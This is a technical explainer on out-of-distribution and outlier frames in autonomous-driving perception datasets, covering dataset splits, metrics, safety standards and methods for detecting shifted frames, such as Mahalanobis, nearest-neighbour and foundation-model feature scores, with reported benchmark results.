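# Out-of-distribution and outlier frames in driving datasets, and their effect on measured perception reliability

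## What makes a driving frame an outlier

An automated vehicle detects cars, people and road surface with perception models, which are neural networks that take in camera images or lidar scans (clouds of points measured with laser light) and output labelled objects or pixels. Engineers train these networks on some recorded driving and test them on other recordings, one frame (a single image or point cloud) at a time. Some frames resemble nothing in the training data, and researchers call these out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers have developed many methods for detecting OOD frames but disagree about what to do with them afterwards, and the choice changes the reliability figure that a developer can report.

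### What a test score covers

Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street images, shows the usual procedure for training and testing a network. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes video recorded from a car in 50 cities, most of them German and the rest in neighbouring countries. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images by hand and gave each region a class, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The benchmark scores 19 of these classes. Developers train a network to fit the annotations of a training set of 2,975 images and compare versions on a validation set of 500 more. The final score comes from 1,525 test images whose annotations the organisers withhold.

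That score is an estimate from a sample. To apply it to new driving, developers commonly assume that training and test frames are independent draws from the distribution the sensor will encounter in operation, and that this distribution does not change over time. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) sets out both assumptions. Even a single dataset can depart from them slightly. Cordts and colleagues scored a network on separate subsets of the Cityscapes test set and found that city size and region changed the result by less than 1.5 percentage points. However, frames from the end of the year scored 3.8 points above the whole test set, and frames from cold days scored 4.5 points above it. They attributed this to the softer light under cloud. They also chose not to record in heavy rain or snow, so the Cityscapes score is not evidence of how a network performs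 in those conditions.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, outlier

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as in-distribution when the joint distribution P(X,Y) of inputs X and labels Y is the same as in training, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs. This definition applies to populations of frames, but in everyday use a single frame is also called OOD if it is unlike the training data.

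An outlier is a single frame, object, pixel or lidar point that lies far from most of the data it is compared with, which need not be the training set. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use "outlier detection" only when all observations are available at once and the majority defines what is normal, as in dataset cleaning. A training set can therefore contain outliers, such as the only frame with a leaf on the windshield.

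Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the classes and their relation to the inputs, P(Y|X), stay the same. Under semantic shift, objects appear whose class was absent from the training labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, so one frame can be an outlier on both. Its examples are night-time driving for covariate shift and an unknown bicycle for semantic shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also defines label shift, in which the frequency of each class changes but its appearance does not.

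The terminology is not settled. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses "novelty" for objects of a new class and reserves "semantic shift" for known objects with unfamiliar attributes or surroundings, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer data.

### Four frames for a Cityscapes model

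Take a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, train it on Cityscapes and give it four new frames.

The snowy street is an example of covariate shift. It contains the same classes of object, such as roads and cars, but snow has changed the brightness and texture almost everywhere, so the whole frame is the outlier.

The tilted camera is also a covariate shift of the whole frame, although a person might see nothing odd in the scene. Cordts and colleagues mounted their cameras behind the windshield and recalibrated them before each recording session, so the training images share much the same viewpoint. In such images, a pixel's position alone gives some information about its class. Predicting the most frequent class at each position, regardless of the image, scores about 10% on their benchmark. A tilt disrupts this link between position and class. By contrast, when a camera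 has a few dead pixels, only those pixels are outliers.

The sofa on the road is a semantic shift because none of the 19 classes fits it. The outlier is a single object in an otherwise ordinary frame. Fishyscapes, one of the benchmarks covered in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023), includes Cityscapes scenes with sofas and other objects pasted in.

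A street in another country is harder to classify, because the country alone does not determine the kind of shift. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) counts Indian streets as a covariate shift, since the look of the whole frame changes. If the street also holds a vehicle for which Cityscapes has no class, the frame contains a semantic outlier as well. In Britain, the objects may all be familiar, and the main difference is that everyone drives on the left.

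Whether a frame is an outlier also depends on which classes the dataset labels, not just on the pixels. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that snow and beach may be background in some datasets but are labelled classes in ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection. If a driving dataset added "snow" as a class, the same snowy street would become a semantic shift for a model trained without that class.

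### Corner cases

Automotive engineers called difficult frames "corner cases" and sorted them by example. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) arranges them in five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect in theory. Schmidt and colleagues instead define a corner case as a frame and label whose joint probability under the training distribution is close to zero. In a semantic corner case, the label and some region of the frame have almost no support in the training data, but the frame as a whole is well supported. In a covariate corner case, the frame as a whole has almost no support, but its labels are familiar. Most of the older scheme can be restated in these terms.

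| Level in Breitenstein and colleagues | Example | What is unusual | Kind of shift in Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels; glare at a tunnel exit | Some or many pixels | Covariate |
| Domain | Piles of snow; driving on the left | The whole frame | Covariate |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | One object | Semantic |
| Scene | A fallen tree; a demonstration | Place or number of known objects | Depends on how sensitive the model is to location |
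| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a trailer | A course of events | Partly outside perception |

The last row shows a limit of the distributional view. A child hidden behind a parked car is a danger that may not show in any property of the current frame, and the remedy is slower driving.

### Far from what, and measured how

A frame is an outlier only relative to a reference set. BDD-Anomaly, another benchmark in Bogdoll and colleagues' survey, treats bicycles as anomalies because every frame with a bicycle, motorcycle or train was moved out of the training and validation data and into a new test set. Fishyscapes excludes sequences in which the obstacle is a bicycle, because Cityscapes has a class for bicycles. Breitenstein and colleagues list a major traffic jam among their corner cases, but Schmidt and colleagues object to such listings because the existing BMW and Daimler systems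 that drive without constant supervision operate only in jams. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, any weather that developers add to the training data stops being a corner case.

The choice of representation, meaning the numbers used to compare a frame with others, matters as much. Schmidt and colleagues took a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, averaged its internal features into one vector per image, and scored new frames by how densely the training vectors lay around them. This score separated Indian from Cityscapes frames almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they scored frames from the same two datasets by the same network's uncertainty, averaged over all pixels, the AUROC was only 0.095. The Indian frames usually received lower uncertainty than the Cityscapes frames, so this measure ranked them as more ordinary. Schmidt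 and colleagues attribute this result to poorly calibrated uncertainty and to the averaging, which can hide large shifts.

Frames also differ in how far out of distribution they are. On Cityscapes images with artificial fog added, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.68 for the thinnest fog to 0.985 for the thickest. Someone has to choose the point in that range at which a frame counts as having "close to zero probability".

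### Splitting by frame, by sequence or by city

The makers of a dataset also determine which test frames are unfamiliar by how they divide the recordings between training and test sets. If only one Cityscapes drive, in one city, had gone through snow, its snowy frames would be unfamiliar test frames only if the whole drive had been placed in the test set.

A random split by frame puts frames from the same snowy drive in both the training and test sets. The test frames then have near-duplicates in the training set, so neither the snow nor the street is new. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from several vehicles and dividing them at random, with 70% for training and 30% for validation.

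A split by recorded sequence keeps each continuous recording whole. If the snowy drive falls into the test set, its weather is new to the model, but its streets may not be, because a training drive may have covered them in dry weather. The nuScenes dataset is split this way, and *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that 79% of its validation frames and 86% of its test frames lie within five metres of a training frame. Splitting the data by area instead cut both shares to about 1%. Models that predict a map of lanes and road edges from sensor data then did considerably worse, some by more than 45 points of mean average precision. Lane maps are an extreme case, because a model can memorise them place by place. The same paper considers the sequence split fair for vehicle detection.

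Splitting a dataset by city makes both the streets and the snow new to the model if the snowy city is in the test set. If that city is in the training set, the test set contains no snow, so the score doesn't measure performance in snow. Cityscapes assigns each city to a single set, but Cordts and colleagues balanced the sets by city size, region and season, so the test streets are new but similar by design to those in training. Ferreira and colleagues note that researchers assume such test splits are in-distribution.

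### The main datasets

Besides Cityscapes, four datasets recur in this literature. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, shows quieter, suburban traffic. Cordts and colleagues counted 0.8 people per image there against 7.0 in Cityscapes, which is a label shift even without unfamiliar objects. BDD100K covers driving in the United States in varied weather and at different times of day. The paper *nuScenes* (2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with camera, lidar and radar frames selected for annotation twice a second. The dataset's creators hand-picked "interesting" scenes, such as those with dense traffic, from 15 hours of driving, so the dataset does not reflect how often such scenes occur in ordinary driving. The official split, according to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), is 700 scenes for training and 150 each for validation and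 test. Waymo's dataset, Waymo Open, is larger, with roughly 190,000 samples against 40,000 in nuScenes, and its official split does not separate areas either.

A model can perform well on a dataset it was not trained on. In 2016, Cordts and colleagues applied a network trained on Cityscapes to two sets of KITTI annotations without retraining it. Its average recall was 70.9% on one set, where the best published result was 61.6%, and 81.2% on the other, where the best was 82.2%.

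### The metrics

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between a prediction and the annotation. For one class it is TP/(TP+FP+FN), where TP is the number of pixels correctly assigned to that class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number of pixels of that class the model missed. The mean over classes is mIoU. In object detection, IoU is computed on boxes, and a detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over a ranking, such as detections ranked by confidence or pixels ranked by outlier score.

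An outlier score is a number that a method assigns to an input, and it is higher when the input looks less like the training data. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary input. FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs flagged as outliers when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers. When outliers are rare, for example 10 among 1,000 frames, chance level is still 0.5 for AUROC but only 0.01 for average precision (AP), and an FPR95 of 5% means about 50 false alarms for nine or ten outliers caught. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as normal when 95% of normal inputs are accepted, and it is not interchangeable with the version defined above.

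A monitor is a component that runs beside the perception model and flags inputs or outputs that should not be trusted. Coverage is the share of outputs the system still accepts, and risk is the error on those accepted outputs. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 frames and a monitor rejects 200 frames, including 60 of the failures. Coverage is then 80%, and risk falls from 10% to 5%, although the model has not improved.

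### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two documents tie these measurements to safety cases for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when a system performs insufficiently without having a fault. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) summarises the parts relevant to perception. The remaining risk must meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle, and developers must evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which are specific conditions of a scenario that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Patel and Jung treat rain as a potential triggering condition, and snow would be a natural candidate for the Cityscapes model. The standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not cover others.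 The second document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only a limited part of the input space, its developers must identify this and report it to the developers of the surrounding system. Such limits belong beside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving function is meant to work.

As Patel and Jung describe them, the two requirements leave open what should happen to the snowy frame. One view is that a monitor should reject it because it lies too far from the training data. Another is that the monitor should predict whether the model is about to make an error, on a snowy frame or a dry one, rather than measure distance. Those who want outliers kept in the test argue that errors on the snowy frame should count in the reported score. A fourth view is that each driving condition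 needs its own reliability claim, so that results from dry streets do not count as evidence about snow until someone has tested the model in snow.

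## Methods that compare a whole frame with the training data

To reject the snowy Cityscapes frame, a monitor needs an outlier score, a number for how unusual the frame is. For most methods, engineers run every training frame through a calculation before deployment and keep a summary of the results. On the road, the monitor runs the new frame through the same calculation, compares the result with the summary and raises an alarm if the outlier score passes a threshold. The methods differ mainly in what they keep in the summary, and many of their failures are due to missing information there. Papers often reverse the sign so that the score measures how ordinary a frame is, but the formulas below all give outlier scores.

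### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network with a narrow middle. Its encoder compresses a frame x into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds a frame x̂ from that code. Engineers train the pair on ordinary frames until x̂ matches x closely, and then use the remaining error as the outlier score:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / (number of pixel values)

The monitor stores only the network's weights. The hope is that a network trained on dry streets will rebuild snow badly.

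Averaging the reconstruction error over all pixels hides small objects. If a sofa covers 1% of the frame and the autoencoder rebuilds it with ten times the usual error, the frame's score rises by only 9%. Ordinary frames can easily differ by more than that, since a busy junction is harder to rebuild than an empty road. Fog can even lower the score when it should raise it, because a frame with less detail is easier to rebuild.

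In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on 12,454 clear-day frames from BDD100K and tested whether its error distinguished new clear-day frames from frames taken in other conditions. The AUROC was 0.61 for rain, 0.64 for dusk and dawn, and 0.78 for night. No method could have reached an AUROC of 1, because some frames labelled as rainy look like clear days and a few labels are wrong.

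### Likelihood and likelihood regret

A variational autoencoder turns the same idea into a probability model. Its encoder outputs a distribution q(z|x) over codes z instead of a single code, and training pulls these distributions towards a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal. The exact likelihood of a frame is too expensive to compute, so the monitor uses a lower bound on its logarithm:

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

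The first term of the ELBO is higher when the reconstruction is good. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, lowers the ELBO when the codes are far from the prior. The outlier score is −ELBO(x), and the monitor again stores only weights.

Likelihood over raw pixels depends heavily on how simple an image is. A smooth grey frame can receive a higher likelihood than the training frames themselves, because it has little detail to get wrong. Likelihood regret is an attempt to cancel this effect. The monitor keeps the decoder fixed, adjusts the code distribution for this one frame until the bound is as high as possible, and takes the gain as the score:

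LR(x) = max_q ELBO(x; q) − ELBO(x; q from the trained encoder)

Likelihood regret measures how much a frame's likelihood rises when a variational autoencoder's encoder is re-optimised for that frame alone. The gain is small for a familiar frame because the trained encoder is already close to the best choice. A visually simple frame has a higher likelihood both before and after re-optimisation, so the effect of simplicity largely cancels out. The method needs a separate optimisation for every frame, which is hard to fit into the tenth of a second between frames. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which likelihood regret detected covariate shift better than variational autoencoders did.

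The other way to avoid the problem is to fit the density to a network's features instead of to pixels. A Gaussian mixture model describes the training features f as a weighted sum of K normal distributions:

p(f) = Σ_k π_k N(f; μ_k, Σ_k)

The score is −log p(f), and the monitor stores a weight, a mean and a covariance matrix for each component. A normalising flow is more flexible. It is an invertible network g that maps the training features to standard normal noise, which gives

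log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J_g(f)|

where the last term corrects for how much g stretches the space around f. Both models can judge only what the features retain. If the network that produces f has learned to ignore fog, no density over f will reveal it.

### Mahalanobis distance

Feature vectors usually spread further in some directions than in others, and plain Euclidean distance ignores this. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread:

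D(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean (0,0) and variances 4 and 1. A frame at (4,0) has Euclidean distance 4 from the mean, and a frame at (0,3) has distance 3. Measured in standard deviations, the frame at (0,3) is the stronger outlier, because its distance is √(9/1) = 3 and that of the frame at (4,0) is √(16/4) = 2.

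Researchers developed the Mahalanobis score for image classifiers. As *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes it, the standard method takes the features from the layer just before the classifier's output, computes one mean per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. A variant called Mahalanobis++ first scales every feature vector to length 1, so that the features better fit the assumption that each class is normally distributed. *MahaVar* adds the variance of the distances across classes to the score, since an ordinary image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from the others. It reports the best average results among the methods compared on ImageNet, but it covers only image classification.

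A street scene has no single class, so a driving monitor cannot use class means. If it measures the Mahalanobis distance D from one mean for all frames, it can miss outliers that lie between clusters in the training data. Suppose daytime frames lie around (−10,0) and night frames around (10,0), in equal numbers, with variance 1 in each cluster. The overall mean is (0,0), so a frame at (0,0) gets a distance of zero, although it is ten within-cluster standard deviations from both cluster means. A mixture of two Gaussians, one for each cluster, would flag this frame as an outlier. With only one Gaussian, the mixture score is D²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks frames in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance.

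### The nearest training frames

The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the training data. It keeps the feature vector of every training frame and measures how far away the k-th closest one lies. Schmidt and colleagues use k = 50 and the squared distance:

s(x) = ‖f − f₍₅₀₎‖²

The two-cluster example causes no trouble here, because a frame halfway between day and night has no close neighbours.

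The storage and search time of nearest-neighbour methods grow with the training set. For the 70,000 training frames of BDD100K, vectors of 768 numbers at four bytes each take about 215 megabytes, against about 2.4 megabytes for one mean and one covariance matrix. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say that the neighbour search adds significant overhead at test time and that the overhead of the Mahalanobis score grows with the square of the feature length. Their score measures how much the diversity of a class's stored features would rise if the new image were added. It stores little more than one direction per class and works about as well when computed from 1% of the training data. Like Kim and Yoon, they tested it only on image classification.

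For driving data, near-duplicate frames are a bigger problem than memory use, because all 50 nearest neighbours of a frame may come from the same drive. The distance to them then reflects how densely that drive was sampled, and a single drive through snow can make snow look well covered.

### Direction on a sphere

Ranjbar and colleagues scale each feature vector to length 1, so that every frame becomes a point v on a sphere. They train the network that produces v without labels, by treating each training image as a class of its own and asking the network to tell it from all the others. Images that look alike end up close together. They then fit a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which plays the part of the normal distribution on a sphere:

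φ(v; μ, κ) = C(κ) exp(κ μᵀv)

The unit vector μ is the mean direction of the training frames, κ measures how tightly they cluster around it, and C(κ) is a normalising constant. The monitor stores the network, μ and κ. For the 128-dimensional features, μ and κ take up 129 numbers.

On the BDD100K test, this score had an AUROC of 0.76 for rain, 0.69 for dusk and dawn, and 0.80 for night. It beat the autoencoder in all three, with the largest margin in rain. Ranjbar and colleagues also removed every frame with a pedestrian from a smaller training set and treated pedestrians as the novelty. The AUROC was 0.73, and it rose to 0.79 when the network also received three consecutive frames and the driver's actions, such as turning or slowing down. Some of that gain probably comes from the way people drive near pedestrians, and this signal may be missing when an automated system is driving.

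Once μ and κ are fixed, the ranking of frames depends only on μᵀv, the cosine of the angle between a frame's feature vector v and the mean direction μ. Averaging a frame's cosine similarity to every training frame gives the same ranking, because that average is the dot product of v with the mean of the training vectors. When Keser and colleagues tested this average on one set of features, it separated Cityscapes frames with synthetic objects from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60, while a normalising flow on the same features reached 0.99. A single direction is therefore a poor summary of some feature spaces. Ranjbar and colleagues considered a mixture of several such distributions, but expected that it would improve benchmark performance and make the method less general.

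### Softmax confidence and energy

The cheapest scores need no stored training features, because they read the output of the perception model. A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f_i into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The outlier score is 1 − max p_i, on the reasoning that a model should be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. ODIN, an extension, divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax and changes the image slightly in a way that affects ordinary images more than outliers. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, give formulas for both. The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as their differences:

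E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i)

Energy can distinguish inputs that have the same largest softmax probability. For example, logits of (12, 10) and (2, 0) both give a largest probability of 0.88, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Their energies are about −12.1 and −2.1, so the second input, which has the higher energy, looks more unusual.

All these scores fail when the model is confidently wrong, which can happen far from the training data. Segmentation adds another difficulty because a frame-level score has to combine the predictions for all the pixels, and large areas of sky and road with confident predictions can outweigh the rest of the frame. The misleading uncertainty score for Indian streets was an average of this kind.

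### Setting the threshold

Engineers set the alarm threshold by scoring ordinary frames that neither the perception model nor the monitor saw in training, then choosing the value that 95% of the scores fall below. Kim and Yoon describe this as the typical calibration. A monitor calibrated this way flags 5% of ordinary frames, or 1,800 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of ordinary driving at 10 frames a second.

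Those 1,800 frames add up to three minutes of driving, and they will come in clusters. Consecutive frames look alike, so the detector may flag an unusual but harmless bridge for several seconds. Waiting for a few flagged frames in a row therefore helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

Setting a stricter threshold requires far more data. To allow one false alarm an hour, engineers would have to know the score that only 1 ordinary frame in 36,000 exceeds. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 frames, so only 25 scores lie above the 95th percentile, and the set provides almost no information about a rate of 1 in 36,000.

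The held-out frames must also come from separate recordings. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, set their threshold at a quantile of the scores of ordinary frames, and compare each of these frames only with frames from other recordings. Otherwise each frame would be compared with near-copies of itself, making the scores and the threshold too low. The threshold would then produce many more false alarms in new places than expected from the chosen quantile.

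None of this guarantees that the monitor will catch a given share of outliers. Ronecker and colleagues found that different kinds of anomaly produced scores in different ranges, so the best threshold for one was wrong for another. Keser and colleagues choose the threshold using a few example outliers, but this helps only if future outliers resemble the examples.

### Comparing a whole test set with a whole training set

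The methods described so far score one frame at a time, while other tests check whether two collections of frames come from the same distribution.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares average similarities. With a kernel k that is large when two frames have similar features, training frames x and x′, and test frames y and y′, it is

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

If the average similarity is 0.6 among training frames, 0.7 among test frames and 0.5 between the sets, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. It would be 0 for identical distributions. To judge whether 0.3 could be due to chance, engineers pool the frames, split them randomly into two sets many times, recompute MMD² for each split and compare 0.3 with the results. With driving data, they should keep each recorded sequence whole when splitting, because shuffling single frames treats near-copies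 as independent evidence and makes chance differences look significant.

A classifier can also test whether two sets of frames differ. Engineers train it to tell training frames from test frames and measure its accuracy on frames held out from its own training. If the two sets are the same size and come from one distribution, accuracy should be near 50%. With 1,000 independent held-out frames, accuracy above about 53% would be unlikely by chance. However, the classifier may succeed by using a trivial cue, such as the tint of a different lens.

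SafeML compares cumulative distributions. For a feature and a class, the empirical cumulative distribution function gives the share of examples at or below each value. Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, compute five distances between the training curve and the test curve:

- Kolmogorov-Smirnov: the largest gap between the two curves.
- Kuiper: the largest gap in one direction plus the largest gap in the other.
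- Cramér-von Mises: the differences summed over many points.
- Anderson-Darling: the same sum, with each difference first divided by its standard deviation.
- Wasserstein: the area between the curves.

The choice of distance affects how large a shift is measured. If a feature takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 in training and 3, 4, 5, 6 in the test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is 2. If the test values are 101 to 104, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 1, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is 100.

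Bergler and colleagues tried this on objects cropped from nuImages, a set of annotated street images from the makers of nuScenes. They trained a classifier on 23 classes, which averaged 91% accuracy on the test crops, and plotted each class's accuracy against its distance from the training data. They report a correlation for all five distance measures. Road barriers are the clearest case, with the lowest accuracy (76%) and a large distance. Barriers come in many shapes, so this may reflect variety within the class more than any change since training. The test crops were a random half of the dataset's own validation set, so the study is weak evidence about drift on the road. The calculation was too slow to run in real time, and they did not settle what distance should count as too large.

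Even a perfect set-level test is of little use for judging a single frame. If 10 of 1,000 test frames contain a sofa and the rest are ordinary, the sofas can move a cumulative curve by at most 0.01. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on two sets of 1,000 independent frames needs a gap of about 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level, so it would miss them. The test will also show a clear difference if the training set is half day and half night and the test set is all day, even though every test frame has close counterparts in training.

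Sikar and Garcez compare single frames by measuring the distance between the distributions of their pixel values. In a driving simulator, they brightened or darkened frames by a fixed amount and compared their histograms with those of unaltered frames. A steering network stayed usable up to a shift of between 40 and 80 on the 0–255 scale. But unaltered frames from different points on the same road also had different histograms. Two of the pairs they list had overlaps of 0.83 and 0.80, where identical images would give 1. Histograms also ignore the position of pixels, so scrambling an image of a street or turning it upside down leaves its histogram unchanged.

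### The comparison of supervisors by Henriksson and colleagues

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) compared the softmax score, ODIN and OpenMax as monitors, which they call supervisors. OpenMax replaces the softmax layer with one that also estimates the probability of an unknown class. They had automotive safety in mind, but they trained their four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The outliers were other photographs (Tiny ImageNet), house numbers (SVHN) and random noise.

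No method was best in every comparison. ODIN had the highest AUROC on the other photographs for all four networks, but the plain softmax score beat it on house numbers for three of them. The softmax score also beat OpenMax in 11 of 12 comparisons, which Henriksson and colleagues attribute to OpenMax being designed for one fixed threshold rather than a sweep over all of them. On noise, with the network VGG16, ODIN and OpenMax had AUROCs of 0.06 and softmax had 0.33, so all three usually ranked noise as more ordinary than real photographs. The noise had produced stronger activations in the network than the training images did.

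They also tested the monitors on versions of each network saved every ten passes through the training data. Between versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the monitors' AUROCs differed by up to 10 points on the photographs and up to 20 points on house numbers. Poor tuning could explain this for ODIN and OpenMax, but the softmax score, which has no parameters to tune, also varied. A developer who retrains a perception model and gets the same accuracy therefore can't assume that a monitor reading its outputs still works.

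Henriksson and colleagues also measured how many ordinary images the monitors wrongly rejected. They mixed equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers, then tightened the threshold until the classifier regained its original accuracy. A perfect monitor would accept 50% of the mixture. With the photographs as outliers, most combinations accepted between 38% and 43.5%, so they rejected between 13% and 24% of the ordinary images.

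These results are only of historical interest for driving perception because they are old and come from very small images. The 2025 benchmark by Keser and colleagues tested some of the same scores on street scenes, and they performed worse there.

### The 2025 corner-case framework

Schmidt and colleagues use one detector for unfamiliar objects and another for covariate shift. For unfamiliar objects, they use segmentation networks that output an uncertainty for each pixel. The network predicts a positive number κ_c for each of K classes. A larger total means more evidence, and the uncertainty is u = K / Σκ_c. With 19 classes, a total of 19 gives the maximum uncertainty of 1, while a total of 190 gives 0.1. For covariate shift, they apply either the Gaussian mixture or the 50th-nearest-neighbour score to each image's averaged features. The baseline is the mean pixel uncertainty of two segmentation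 networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, and the table gives the AUROC for distinguishing other frames from Cityscapes frames.

| Test frames | Gaussian mixture | 50th nearest neighbour | Mean uncertainty, U3HS | Mean uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian streets | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.095 | 0.702 |
| A2D2 (Audi's German dataset) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.370 | 0.185 |
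| ACDC (real fog, rain, snow, night) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| Cityscapes with synthetic rain | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.446 | 0.497 |
| Cityscapes with synthetic fog | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.502 | 0.660 |

The two feature scores barely differ, so on these frames the choice of features mattered more than the choice of density estimate. Schmidt and colleagues included A2D2 as a minor shift and Indian streets as a major one, yet the monitor separated both from Cityscapes almost perfectly. A high AUROC here shows only that the frames differ from Cityscapes in some way, and the difference could come from the camera as well as the street.

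The method also detects sensor faults if they are large enough. Schmidt and colleagues painted white boxes over 0.7% to 11.9% of the image and added random noise of increasing strength. Detection improved steadily with severity, and the rank correlations between severity and AUROC were above 0.99. They left out smaller boxes because the monitor did not detect them reliably. This is expected because the monitor averages features over the whole image, so it would also miss a few dead pixels.

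Schmidt and colleagues then built a dataset in which both kinds of shift occur together. They added synthetic fog at three densities to Lost and Found, a set of street scenes with small obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo. They ran the object detectors and the frame-level monitor on the same images.

| Fog density | Obstacle AP, U3HS | Obstacle AP, Prior2Former | Frame-level AUROC for fog |
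|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 66.6 | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7 | 67.6 | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 | 68.2 | 0.703 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 | 69.6 | 0.882 |

In fog, U3HS's average precision for obstacle pixels fell by about six points, and its FPR95 rose from 26% to over 40% at every density. Prior2Former's average precision rose slightly as the fog thickened, which Schmidt and colleagues describe as robustness without explaining the rise. A frame-level alarm for thick fog would therefore have been a useful warning for U3HS but, for this task, a false alarm for Prior2Former. The fog was also harder to detect here than on Cityscapes at every density.

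### Features from foundation models

The scores above mostly use features from networks trained on one driving dataset or on small photographs. Since 2025, researchers have also used features from vision foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on very large and varied image collections. Examples include CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description. A monitor built on such a model needs no access to the perception model, which a supplier may keep secret.

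Keser and colleagues computed such features for the Cityscapes training frames, fitted several density models to them and tested whether the densities could be used to detect shifted frames. They compared the results with scores from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.

| Score (AUROC) | Lost and Found obstacles | Synthetic objects | Synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
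| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| ODIN | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm (size of the network's gradients) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CLIP features, Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-trained features, flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO features, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Energy provided no information about any of the four shifts. The nearest-neighbour row is harder to interpret because Schmidt and colleagues obtained 0.989 on synthetic rain with a score of the same family, compared with 0.42 for Keser and colleagues. Both used features from networks trained on Cityscapes, but the networks and the rain images differed, so knowing which method a monitor uses is little help in predicting how well it will work.

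A network of the same design as the one in the best row, but trained only on ImageNet, came close on weather and fell further behind on objects, so much of the success with weather does not depend on a foundation model. The choice of foundation model also matters. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary frames, the monitors built on DINOv2 accepted 83% to 92% of frames with light synthetic fog. A likely reason is that a model trained to recognise things in any weather learns to ignore the weather. The best monitor caught every frame with raindrops on the lens but accepted about a third of the real rainy frames in ACDC, where the rain is in the scene rather than on the lens. Keser and colleagues also used the score to filter frames before segmentation, which is relevant to the argument for rejecting frames.

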